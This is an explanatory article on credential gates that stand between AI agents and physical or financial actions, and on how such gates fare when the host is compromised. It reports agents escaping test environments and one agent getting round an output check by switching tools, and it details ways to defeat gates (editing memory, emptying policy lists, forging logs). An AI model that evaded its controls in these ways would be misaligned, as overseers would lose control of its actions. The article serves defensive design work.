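# Credential gates on AI actuation commands, and whether they survive a compromised host operating system

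## What it takes to refuse every command without a credential

A credential gate sits between an AI system and the equipment or services it can affect, and refuses any actuation command that arrives without valid proof of authority. Such a command might run a motor at 900 revolutions a minute, open a valve by a third, or pay an invoice. The proof is an identity token, a piece of data with a signature or a keyed checksum that shows who may issue the command. Engineers have long put such gates in front of human users and ordinary programs, and AI agents now need them too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes every tool call by an agent as an authenticated action, taken under the agent's identity and within the limits of its credentials.

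The host is the machine on which the AI system or the gate runs, together with its operating system and any hypervisor (the software layer that lets several virtual machines share one computer). Host compromise means an attacker runs code with the highest privileges of that operating system or hypervisor. On an ordinary computer, the attacker can then read the gate's memory, replace its code, or send commands directly to the equipment. Whether the gate can still refuse commands without a credential depends on where it runs and what hardware isolates it from the host.

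### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks each reference a program makes to data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson's example includes input and output devices as well as files, so the concept also fits a motor or a valve.

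Anderson required the mechanism to be tamperproof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the security that depends on it. The system must also invoke it every time. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls constant checking "complete mediation". For actuation commands, this means that every command passes through the gate because no other path to the actuator exists.

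Anderson insisted that the check run every time because any programs exempt from it become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamperproof and small. Security engineers now use the term trusted computing base for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Exempting a component from the check enlarges that base, even if nobody documents the exemption.

Anderson tried the requirements on GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement. The operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism itself, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times, so it was not tamperproof. The companion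 volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), traced the weakness to the design of such systems. An operating system that can reach all of memory is safe only if every part of it is correct, so the check has to cover the operating system as well as the users' programs.

The same argument applies to a gate that runs as an ordinary process under Linux. The Linux kernel can read and write that process's memory, so the kernel is part of the gate's trusted computing base. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine loads only some of them, but nobody has verified even that part in Anderson's sense. Such a gate can still stop a misbehaving program that lacks high privileges, but it has no defence of its own against the kernel.

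Anderson also said that the concept assumes correct identification of every user, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Those assumptions were reasonable for a guarded computer room, but they are harder to justify when the user is an AI agent and the device is on a factory floor at the end of a long cable.

### Four jobs that different components may do

A gate has to do four separate jobs to refuse unauthorised commands, and a failure in any one of them is enough to let a forbidden command through.

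- Keeping the key. Whoever holds the signing key can produce a valid token for any command at all, and the gate will pass it.
- Deciding. Some component has to judge whether a particular command should go ahead. If an attacker can deceive that component, the key can stay perfectly secret and the forbidden command will still carry a genuine signature.
- Controlling the only path to the actuator. If the motor also obeys a service port, a debug interface or a second driver, an attacker can ignore the gate.
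- Executing the approved command. A component behind the gate may run something other than what the gate checked, through a fault, through malicious code, or because somebody changed the command in the interval.

Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, make similar distinctions in EBL-Core, their specification for how an AI-generated action may acquire the authority to run. A decision to allow an action does not yet give anyone the power to perform it. A separate step issues a grant for that exact action, and the external effect follows only after another step redeems the grant. They state that the specification covers deciding, issuing and redeeming but assumes that the deployment provides complete mediation and faithful execution, so a system could fully conform to EBL-Core and still have a second cable to the motor that bypasses these steps.

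In industrial plants, the second cable is almost normal. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) interviewed plant operators for guidance published in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, CISA found that many control networks still use protocols with no authentication, so anyone who reaches the network can issue commands or alter messages in transit. Versions with authentication have existed since the early 2000s, but operators told CISA that upgrading a component to use them can cost as much as the component did. Some plants instead put a gateway in front of the old equipment. It authenticates traffic between network segments, but traffic between the gateway and the device remains unauthenticated. Of the four jobs, such a gateway does the deciding well, but it controls the path only as far as its own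 output socket.

### A dosing pump at 2.0 mL/min

Suppose a dosing pump feeds disinfectant into a drinking-water line. An AI system that monitors water quality requests that the pump run at 2.0 mL/min. A separate service, the issuer, checks the request against its rules and signs a token. The token travels through the AI system's host to a gate directly in front of the pump's motor driver.

| Field | Value in the example |
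|---|---|
| Issuer | Dosing controller, building A |
| Device | Pump 3 |
| Command | Run |
| Parameters | Rate 2.0 mL/min |
| Counter | 1042 |
| Expiry | 14:05:10, ten seconds after issue |
| Signature | Computed over all six fields above with the issuer's private key |

The signed parameters should include the unit. If the signature covered only the number 2.0, an attacker who changed the unit from millilitres to litres would raise the dose a thousandfold without invalidating the signature. Wu and colleagues handle this by converting an action to one fixed, complete representation and computing a commitment to it, such as a cryptographic hash: id(x) = Commit(Canon(x)). A grant for x is not valid for any action with a different identifier, and an action with a missing parameter cannot receive a grant.

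When the token arrives, the gate works through these checks and refuses the command at the first failure:

1. It verifies the signature against the issuer's public key. This stops forgery, and it also stops anyone from changing the rate, the unit or any other field on the way.
2. It looks up whether this issuer may command this pump. A genuine key that belongs to the lighting system fails here.
3. It compares the device field with its own identity, so that nobody can redirect a token meant for pump 4.
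4. It compares the expiry with its clock. A token that an attacker intercepted and held back for a worse moment is useless after ten seconds.
5. It requires the counter to be higher than the last one it accepted, and it stores the new value before the pump moves. This stops replay, the repeated use of a token that was valid once.
6. It passes the driver the rate from the token it has just checked, never a second copy supplied alongside. This closes the gap in which somebody could change the parameters after approval.

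The gate must verify the signature before it stores the counter. Otherwise, an attacker could send a forged token with an enormous counter, and the gate would reject the forgery but then refuse every genuine token as out of date. If the gate writes the counter before the pump moves, a power cut between the two steps loses the command. For a disinfectant, one lost dose is usually easier to correct than a double one.

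Counters and clocks also need protection. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce (a number used once) prevents replay only if something records that the token has been spent. They tested their reference implementation with 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 trials. The test used a simulated financial transfer and an in-memory store, and the host was not hostile. An attacker who can restore an older copy of the gate's storage can make a spent token appear unused, so the last accepted counter needs as much protection from tampering as the keys do. An attacker who can set the gate's clock back can make an expired token valid again.

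If the gate uses a keyed checksum, an attacker who breaks into it can copy its secret and make new tokens, because the same secret is used to create and check them. A gate that checks signatures holds only a public key, which can't be used to make tokens. The attacker would have to replace that key with their own, and the gate must prevent this.

### Bearer tokens and command-bound tokens

Most software services use bearer tokens, which are much weaker than the pump's token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key. API keys, the fixed strings that programs and AI agents commonly use to log in to outside services, also work for whoever holds them. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe these keys as a primary target for state-sponsored thieves because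 they give lasting and often broad access. Granting access only for the length of a task shortens the time in which a thief can act, but during that time the thief has all the access the agent had.

An intermediate kind of token ties use to a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies a scheme in which a client signs a fresh proof for each web request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The proof covers the request's method and address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token, but not the message body. If the pump's rate travelled in the body, the same proof would be valid for 2.0 and for 20 mL/min. Fett and colleagues leave the integrity of the message to the encrypted connection, which protects it in transit but not from a compromised machine at either end. They also set aside the case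 in which hostile code runs inside the client and can use the key without copying it, because they see no feasible defence at that layer.

A command-bound token, like the pump's, is valid once, for a short time, and only for one exact command with its parameters. A thief who copies it can obtain only one run of pump 3 at 2.0 mL/min before 14:05:10, which the issuer had already approved. The host that carries the token can lose or delay the command but can't change it. Binding doesn't stop an attacker who can persuade the issuer to sign a token for 20 mL/min, because it protects a command only after the issuer has approved it.

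### Hardware that keeps the host out

If the gate or the issuer must share a machine with an operating system that may be compromised, only hardware can separate them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is meant to stop the host operating system from reading or changing the memory and code inside it. TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm, splits one chip into a normal world for the ordinary operating system and a secure world, and can reserve some devices for the secure world. A confidential virtual machine extends protection to a whole virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how one such design works on AMD's server processors. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects attempts to swap, replay or remap that memory. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual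 machine and controls the devices it uses, so a gate inside the virtual machine can make its decisions in a protected place but does not automatically control the path to the pump.

Attestation lets a remote party check what is running in a TEE. On the AMD design, a small separate processor on the same chip computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report with a key that traces back to fuses set in the factory. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. An issuer could release its signing key only to a gate with the right hash. Asad and colleagues stress that the measurement identifies the software but does not show how it behaves, so a program with a flaw or a back door still produces a valid report. The scheme also depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and researchers have forged reports on one early generation of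 chips.

Measured boot applies the same idea to a machine's start-up. Each piece of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control, and adds it to a running record, usually in a security chip called a TPM. The record's new value is a hash of its old value joined to the latest component's hash, so software that loads later cannot erase earlier entries. The record is useful only if another party inspects it and withholds a key or a permission when it looks wrong, because measured boot does not itself stop a bad component from loading. The record also describes software only as it was when it loaded, so an attacker who breaks into correctly loaded software later need not change the record.

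### Four attackers, and which machine is the host

The value of any of these mechanisms depends on what the attacker already controls. Four attacker positions cover the cases that matter, and each is stronger than the one before in most respects.

- The process attacker runs code inside the agent's own process, or steers the agent itself. This attacker can use every token and key in the process's memory, but the operating system still enforces its limits.
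- The host attacker has full control of the host operating system. Ordinary processes have no secrets from this attacker, who can also load drivers, set the system clock and address any device that the operating system can address.
- The platform attacker also controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware. Asad and colleagues list what a hostile hypervisor can do: among other things, rewrite the tables that map memory, inject interrupts, and pause or copy a virtual machine at will.
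- The physical attacker can touch the equipment, and so can probe the memory bus, disturb the power supply or rewire the pump.

AMD's design is meant to defend against the platform attacker, but it still relies on AMD's own security firmware, which is separate from the firmware that starts the main processor. Asad and colleagues place physical attacks outside the design's scope and note that researchers have carried out practical ones against current TEEs. A physical attacker can also bypass the electronics and move an actuator directly, for example by turning a valve by hand.

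On a robot, "the host" is the onboard computer's operating system, typically some version of Linux, which runs the planning software and the drivers that control the motors. Robots often have no hypervisor, in which case the platform attacker differs from the host attacker mainly in controlling the firmware. On a cloud server, the host is the operating system and hypervisor underneath the customers' virtual machines. An agent that gains the highest privileges inside its own virtual machine has therefore not compromised the host, but it controls any ordinary gate running in that virtual machine as completely as a host attacker would.

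In 2026, OpenAI and other AI developers reported that their own agents had left test environments, so gate designers can realistically assume a compromised host.

### Forcing a command and blocking one

An attacker may try to make the actuator carry out a command that the rules forbid, such as 20 mL/min (forcing), or to prevent a command that the rules permit (blocking). Cryptography and protected memory can do a great deal to prevent forcing but very little to prevent blocking, because whoever controls the host can drop the message, stop the gate or switch off the machine. Asad and colleagues say that AMD's design does not guarantee availability against an adversary who controls the power switch.

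A fail-closed gate refuses commands whenever it is unreachable, faulty or unable to decide whether a command is authorized. This follows from a principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper that access should rest on explicit permission, never on the absence of a prohibition. If the gate failed open, an attacker could force any command through by crashing it. Failing closed prevents this, but it makes it easy for an attacker to block every command by crashing the gate.

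That trade-off is usually tolerable for a payment service but may not be in a physical plant. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the Department of Energy, the FBI and others, calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends documented override procedures, possibly with short-lived and closely audited accounts. Such an override is another path to the actuator, so it undoes complete mediation unless it has its own check. Help Net Security reports that operators in the February guidance worried that an expired certificate might cause equipment to discard a critical safety message. Some considered not enforcing expiry at first, which would also leave old credentials usable. Operators also doubted that older devices could check signatures fast enough to meet one standard for electrical substations, which allows certain protection messages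 no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end.

Blocking a "stop" command can also have the same effect as forcing the pump to run. If pump 3 is already running and an attacker suppresses the order to halt, it keeps dosing the water. The token's expiry does not help, because it limits when the pump may start but does not limit how long it may run. A signed duration would help, provided that the pump enforces it without further messages from the host. A designer could instead let anyone stop the pump without a token, but water that receives no disinfectant is dangerous too. The safe state when commands stop arriving depends on the process the pump serves, and someone has to determine that state before choosing how the gate should fail.

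## The Unfireable Safety Kernel, a software gate on a trusted host

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe a gate designed so that the AI agent stops whenever the gate stops. Their company, ARYA Labs, published the design in June 2026 with open-source code in Rust, a programming language that rules out most memory errors. The gate is entirely software and runs on ordinary computers, which Dobrin and Chmiel assume no attacker controls.

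The design addresses a weakness in safety checks that run inside the agent's own program. Many agents run in Python, which lets a running program replace its own modules and functions, so an agent that can execute code can swap a check for one that always approves. It can also avoid the check by using a tool that the check does not cover. Dobrin and Chmiel call any AI system with this much access to its own runtime "escapable", a category that includes systems that write and run code, systems that modify themselves, and groups of cooperating agents.

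### From a request to a signed permission

The gate, called the safety kernel, is a separate process and not part of the Linux kernel. The agent's program can send it requests but cannot write to its code, configuration or stored state. The list of addresses at which the gate accepts requests is set at compile time, so an agent cannot register a new tool through the gate's own interface. A second process, called the policy sidecar, holds the rules that have to change during operation, such as which modules a worker program may import. It accepts changes only from certain roles and limits the size of those changes.

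A request has to pass four checkpoints, and any of them can refuse it:

1. The web server, nginx, asks the safety kernel about each incoming request before passing it on. This catches traffic that arrives by an unplanned route, such as an exposed debug port.
2. Middleware in the application checks every request to a protected function. This is the main enforcement point.
3. A hook at the place where the application calls a tool checks again, in case somebody misconfigured the function above it.
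4. The client library that talks to the safety kernel contains a circuit breaker, a software switch that refuses calls locally for a while after the safety kernel has failed to answer.

If the safety kernel approves, it issues a signed token with an expiry time and a nonce, and it rejects any reuse of that token before it expires. An unreachable safety kernel, an error message, an unreadable reply and a bad signature all count as refusals. The agent's supervising software will not start it unless the safety kernel is reachable, and the agent halts consequential actions if it loses contact for longer than the circuit breaker allows. An attacker who floods the safety kernel with requests therefore causes an outage, which Dobrin and Chmiel leave to the operator.

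Each approval also adds an entry to an append-only log. The safety kernel signs the entry with its own key, and the chain of entries is signed with the operator's key, which the safety kernel never holds. Dobrin and Chmiel added this because a corrupted gate could approve everything, and all four checkpoints would then let it through. Anyone with the operator's public key, the policy and the original request can work out what the decision should have been and compare it with the log. This reveals a bad approval but does not prevent it. The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, whose public logs expose wrongly issued website certificates in the same way.

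The four checkpoints differ in strength. The client library runs inside the calling program, and the tool hook probably does too, so by the paper's reasoning an agent that executes code could alter them. These two are useful mainly against mistakes. Against a hostile agent, the design depends on the separate process and on network rules that leave no other route to the equipment. To catch gaps in that arrangement, a build test rejects any deployment that lacks a checkpoint, and a background process, the reconciler, searches for approved actions that did not pass through the expected checkpoints.

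### 704 refusals, on the makers' own list of attacks

ARYA Labs built the gate to govern one of its products, a world model (a program that predicts how its surroundings will behave) that proposes and applies changes to its own components. In the main test, Dobrin and Chmiel used a copy of the production system and had an adversary try to rewrite its protected core. The core included the policy, the rules on autonomy and the safety kernel itself. The adversary attempted 1,000 self-modifications. The gate refused all 704 that targeted the core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. Dobrin and Chmiel then set the permitted level of autonomy to zero, which acts as a kill switch, and the gate refused 300 further modifications, including 91 harmless ones.

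The Unfireable Safety Kernel also reports a separate campaign of 6,240 authorization requests, which found no bypass. The requests included forged operator orders, replayed tokens and substituted keys. Of these, 6,038 went to the compiled gate over a network connection, and the rest tested the decision logic alone. All 3,015 forgeries sent over the network failed. A genuine operator order succeeded, so the gate was not refusing every request.

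Dobrin and Chmiel tested their own product against their own list of attacks. They have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment, and they say the result is evidence about the attacks they tried, not proof that no others exist. The totals also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a gate with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same request every time. The eight classes of attack in the first stage of the campaign are more informative than the thousands of repetitions.

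The testers recorded the gate's decisions but did not confirm that approved changes took lasting effect. Outsiders can rerun many of the project's tests from the public code, but not this test, because it ran inside a larger system. The testers also assumed, without testing, that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or write to the policy sidecar's environment.

The developers had earlier rewritten the gate from Python to Rust, and some changes in its behaviour went unnoticed until after deployment. Before switching over, they required both versions to produce byte-identical tokens for 1,000 generated requests, apart from four fields such as the nonce and timestamps, and to reject 17 classes of attack with identical reasons. Both tests passed. After deployment, a daily test replayed 570 cases against the live system, and its first run found nine divergences that the smaller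 sampled test before release had missed. These included differences in how the gate handled malformed requests, the order of its checks and its decisions. The developers assigned each divergence to a documented category, correcting the test's expectations in some cases and the Rust code in others.

### What the proofs cover

Tests can only cover the cases somebody thought to run, so Dobrin and Chmiel also offer two machine-checked proofs that the gate fails closed. The first uses Z3, a program that searches for a way to make a logical statement false. They proved the following over a model of the gate, for every possible state σ:

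gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ) ⇒ allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ)

Z3 proved that if the system is configured to fail closed and an action gets through, then the safety kernel approved that action and no communication error occurred. A second check confirmed that the model also contains a configuration that fails open, so the theorem's fail-closed condition rules out a case that the model allows.

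A model may differ from the program it describes. For the second proof the authors therefore used Kani, a tool that checks Rust code itself against every possible input. Kani covered one function, called gate_decision, which belongs to the circuit breaker in the client library. The function has three inputs:

- the breaker's state, which is closed (calls flow normally), open (recent failures, so calls stop) or half-open (one trial call may go through);
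- whether the cooling-off period has ended;
- whether a trial call is already under way.

These allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and an ordinary test in the same project tests them all. Kani showed that the breaker lets the client try to contact the safety kernel only when the breaker is closed, when it is half-open with no trial under way, or when it is open and the cooling-off period has ended. The function never handles the command, the token or the policy.

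Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they tested token signing and checking, the log's structure and policy evaluation, but did not prove them correct. A bug in any of these could lead the gate to approve 20 mL/min for the dosing pump without contradicting either proof. One strength of the Kani proof is that the live program calls the same function that Kani checked, so there is no separate model that could fall out of step with the code. But the proof assumes that the function's inputs are true. The breaker works out two of them from its clock and its locks, and Dobrin and Chmiel say they still need to check whether heavy load could make it treat an unreachable gate as reachable.

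### Gates that the agent's framework must call

Two other designs from 2026 rely on the agent's framework, the software that carries out a language model's tool calls. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a credential signed by a registry that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. The framework pauses before each tool call and sends it to a policy engine, which refuses anything the passport doesn't allow. The engine applies fixed rules, so even if an attacker persuades the model to request a payment, the engine still checks the payment against a numerical limit.

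Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. The company runs a public contest in which people try to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers, and offers $5,000 for beating the hardest level. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded, while at the hardest level none of 879 did. The policy at that level gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero. The result therefore shows that persuading the model did not get around the engine, but gives little evidence of how well the engine separates good payments from bad ones. Uchibeke notes that contestants tended to try persuasion rather than attack the software.

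The paper describes the claim that no call can avoid the engine as "a proposition conditioned on platform trust, not a theorem", because no analysis of the engine can prove that the framework will call it. An attacker who controls the framework's runtime can skip the check.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) makes the program that performs an action (the executor) part of the defence. Faramesh converts each proposed action to a standard form, computes its hash and decides whether to permit, defer or deny the action. A permit comes with a signed artifact for that hash, much like the pump's command-bound token, and the executor should refuse to act without one. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, all 10,000 direct calls without an artifact failed, and no action ran twice in a million duplicate requests.

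Fatmi's figure for "coverage" in normal operation, 0.9993, is harder to interpret. The paper defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid artifact. Taken literally, the figure means that about seven attempts in 10,000 got past the gate. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but these would better explain why some requests failed than why others ran without a valid artifact.

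Fatmi calls the boundary non-bypassable by construction, but assumes that executors obey its decisions. The specification requires frameworks to route every action through the gate and declares any other path non-conformant, but this rule does not physically prevent a bypass.

Dobrin and Chmiel raise this objection against similar products from Galileo and Microsoft, in which the agent's side has to call the control. They report that Galileo's own launch material describes an agent that got round an output check by performing the same action through a different tool. They say their safety kernel leaves the agent no such choice, but this is true only where the operator has closed every other route. The kernel therefore also depends on correct deployment, but the operator is responsible for that rather than the agent's framework, and the build test and the reconciler check for omissions.

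| Gate | What has to hold for it to be unavoidable | Reported decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Unfireable Safety Kernel | The host, the network checkpoints and the operator's key systems are trustworthy | 99% of requests within 497 ms at 20 simultaneous requests; 99% within 10 ms in a separate test on the production host |
| Faramesh | Frameworks route actions through the gate and executors obey it | Median 2.24 ms; 95% within 9.61 ms |
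| Open Agent Passport | The framework's runtime is uncompromised and calls the hook | Median 53 ms on the company's servers, without the client's network delay; 174 ms when run locally |

These times come from different machines and workloads, so they do not show which design is fastest. Dobrin and Chmiel do not explain why their two figures differ, and they report that the Rust version slowed down at 100 simultaneous requests. A half-second delay would not matter for a dosing pump, but even Faramesh would often be too slow for the substation messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds.

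### The case for checks inside the agent

A check inside the agent's program has access to every step the agent takes, which is why Galileo put its check there. Errico (2026) explains in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that an agent may be permitted to read customer records and to send email, and the harm may come only from doing both in that order. A gate that receives only the outgoing email cannot detect that it contains the records. Context can also show that a seemingly dangerous action is acceptable, such as deleting database entries after the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. Errico therefore wants the gate to collect the user's original request, the data the agent has read and its earlier actions, and to suspend an action when that context is insufficient for a decision.

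Isolation tools have the opposite weakness. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent that tries to charge $500 when its limit is $100. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, lets the charge through because the payment service is a permitted address, while a check on the tool call can block it based on the amount. But the first version of the Open Agent Passport checks each call separately, so an attacker could get a large payment through by splitting it into small ones. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

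The pump has the same problem, since many separately approved runs at 2.0 mL/min can add up to an overdose. An external gate can catch this by keeping a running total, but it cannot easily detect that the agent requested the runs because it had misread a sensor. Dobrin and Chmiel suggest combining the two approaches, with a product such as Galileo's supplying the rules and the safety kernel evaluating them outside the agent. This would protect the rules, but the kernel would still rely on the agent's process to report what the agent had read, and a compromised agent could falsify that report.

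### Who should hold an agent's credential

A related dispute concerns OAuth, the standard behind most bearer tokens. In OAuth, a client program obtains an access token from an authorization server and presents it to the service it needs to use. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that an AI agent should act as the client. They work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, and their proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

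Dobrin and Chmiel, responding to the March 2026 version, accept this approach for identifying the calling agent but reject it for deciding what the agent may do. OAuth assumes that the token represents the client's intention. With an AI agent, they argue, the operator's intention is the one that counts, and the agent is what is being controlled. Making the agent the client gives the credential to the controlled party, which then decides when to use it.

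The July version of the draft does not address them directly, but it partly answers them. Kasselman and colleagues distinguish the agent, an ordinary program, from the language model it consults. The model must not have access to any credential, so an attacker who manipulates it through a malicious document cannot make it reveal a token. The authorization server makes the final decision, and a user's click on a confirmation box inside the agent does not count as authorization. The draft also describes transaction tokens, which are tied to details such as an amount, much as a command-bound token is tied to a command.

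These measures prevent theft better than they prevent misuse. A model that cannot read a token can still ask the agent's program to use it, and the program can do so for anything within the token's scope unless something else intervenes. Transaction tokens mainly protect the steps inside the service that receives the request, while the agent itself still presents the broader access token. The objection is therefore strong against broad access tokens and weaker where the authorization server approves each consequential action separately. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the calling program also receives a token, but the token expires quickly and works only once, which limits the damage.

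On a compromised host, both arrangements expose whatever the agent's program holds. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues says that storing keys in hardware can reduce the risk of theft, but it does not require this. Its details may still change, since an IETF working group has adopted it and is developing it under a new name.

### The same gate on a compromised host

Dobrin and Chmiel explicitly assume a trusted host, meaning that ordinary access control, monitoring and patching protect the agent's machine, the network checkpoints and the systems that hold the operator's keys. The design does not claim to withstand an attacker who has full control of a Linux machine running both the agent and the safety kernel. The consequences of such a compromise, described below, follow from how Linux works, not from a published attack on the product.

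Process separation doesn't protect the safety kernel from Linux, so an attacker who controls Linux can rewrite the safety kernel in memory. Rust prevents a program from corrupting its own memory by mistake, but it doesn't protect that memory from the operating system. The Kani proof remains true of the source code, but the processor runs whatever the attacker has put in memory. The Z3 theorem applies only to a system configured to fail closed, and the attacker can change the configuration. The reconciler compares the hash of the running software image with a signed list of releases, but altering the program in memory doesn't change the image. If the reconciler runs on the same host, the attacker can alter it too.

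The safety kernel's process needs its signing key to issue tokens, so an attacker who controls the host can copy the key and use it elsewhere until somebody revokes it. The operator's key is safer in separate hardware, as "The Unfireable Safety Kernel" suggests. The paper also accepts a key generated by a software tool, and the attacker could copy that key too if its file were left on the compromised host.

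An attacker who can edit the policy sidecar's data may not need to forge anything. The sidecar allows everything on a path whose list of patterns is empty, so the attacker can empty the list and get an approval with a genuine signature. The 704-attempt test assumed that the adversary could not edit this data.

An attacker who controls the host can rewrite the web server's configuration and the host's firewall rules, or send a command straight to the pump. The rule that the agent cannot run without the safety kernel does not help, because the attacker does not need the agent. A firewall on a separate device keeps working, but if it identifies machines by network address, it cannot distinguish the attacker's traffic from the gate's when both come from the same host.

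Moving the safety kernel to a second machine helps considerably, provided that only that machine can reach the pump. An attacker on the agent's host can then submit requests in the agent's name but cannot read the gate's keys or bypass the gate. The second machine can be simpler and easier to defend because it runs no agent. But it still has an operating system, and an attacker who takes it over gains everything described above.

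Log entries that the operator has already signed and someone outside has copied remain reliable evidence, because the attacker cannot change or delete them without breaking signatures or hashes that an outsider can check. Entries that have not yet left the host lack this protection, so the interval between outside copies determines how much history the attacker can erase.

New entries are less trustworthy because the attacker can sign them with the stolen gate key. The attacker cannot add the operator's signature, but the operator's system may endorse false entries if it signs new ones automatically. Recomputing the decision exposes a fraud only if the recorded policy and request are accurate, but the attacker can log a request for 2.0 mL/min while sending the pump a command for 20. Fatmi describes the same limit in Faramesh, whose log is evidence of what the gate decided but not of whether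 the equipment complied.

A command that bypasses the gate leaves no entry in the log. To find it, the operator needs a separate record of what the pump did, for example from a flow meter that reports to a machine outside the attacker's control. Comparing that record with the log would reveal the extra disinfectant, but only after the pump had delivered it.

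## Signing keys in separate hardware, and the Bybit theft

An attacker who takes over the safety kernel's host can copy the kernel's signing key and issue permissions from anywhere. A hardware keystore prevents this copying because it is a separate chip or device that generates the private key internally and never releases it. Smart cards and TPM chips are small keystores, while banks and certificate issuers run larger ones called hardware security modules (HSMs). A program on the host refers to the key by a temporary number, sends the keystore some data and gets a signature back, so even a complete copy of the host's memory doesn't contain the key.

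The attacker can still request signatures, because the keystore's legitimate requests also come from the host. If the pump's issuer runs on a compromised host, the attacker can use the issuer's connection to the keystore to obtain a token for 20 mL/min. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) call this a confused-deputy problem, because the keystore cannot check requests against what the operator intended and so signs any request that arrives over an open session.

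Disconnecting the compromised machine may not end the misuse, because a basic keystore signs whatever data it receives, including the expiry and the counter. An attacker can collect tokens dated for next month and use them after losing access to the host. The operator would then have to replace the key even though nobody had copied it.

### What Bybit's signers approved

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in a theft on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a cold wallet, a store of cryptocurrency whose signing keys stay offline. A smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, released the funds only with signatures from at least three people. Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on the website of another company, Safe.

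The attack began at Safe. According to a timeline from the forensic firm Sygnia, relayed in Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, a Safe developer downloaded a software project disguised as a stock-investment simulator. The attackers stole credentials from the developer's computer and worked inside Safe's Amazon cloud account from 5 to 17 February, during the developer's usual hours. The Daily Hodl (2025) reports that they had taken session tokens, temporary credentials that also worked for the attackers.

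At 15:29 UTC on 19 February, the attackers apparently replaced a script that Safe's website sends to visitors' browsers, according to forensic findings (Richardson, 2025, *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*). Investigators later found the altered script in saved browser files. It had disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*).

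The security firm NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) shows that the script worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the script sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet software for signature. It then restored the original details, so the next signer also saw the expected transfer. The transaction they actually signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own, and the attackers took 401,347 ether and other assets.

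The public record leaves some doubt about which devices the signers used. CoinChapter's *Safe Wallet Exposed in $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* reports that the founder of Binance, a rival exchange, asked how the attackers had got past verification on Ledger devices. Ledger makes hardware wallets, which are small devices that store cryptocurrency keys and usually have their own screen. Rivas and colleagues discuss hardware wallets only as a possibility. If the signers did use them, the devices protected the keys but still signed the attackers' transaction.

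The signatures were as closely tied to one command as the pump's token is. Before executing the transaction, the smart contract checked the signatures against the transaction's details and confirmed that they were valid for it. Of the gate's four jobs, only deciding failed, because the signers were looking at a different transaction from the one they signed.

The attackers did this without compromising Bybit's hosts, by controlling one script on a web page. According to a Bybit release, two forensic firms found no sign of intrusion in the company's own infrastructure. An attacker with full control of a signer's computer could do the same and also alter what every other program on it displays.

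The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code, and that Safe had rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's server now rejects a proposed transaction whose signature does not match its details. This check catches the mismatch that the script created when it restored the original details, but it does not stop an attacker from submitting the malicious transaction with a matching signature and changing what the web page shows instead.

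### A signing service for an untrusted agent

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, designed a system for AI agents that sign documents and software changes. They assume that hidden instructions in an email or web page may already have misled the agent, so the system puts four layers of checks in front of the keystore:

1. Registration: the operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, so an unknown program cannot open a session.
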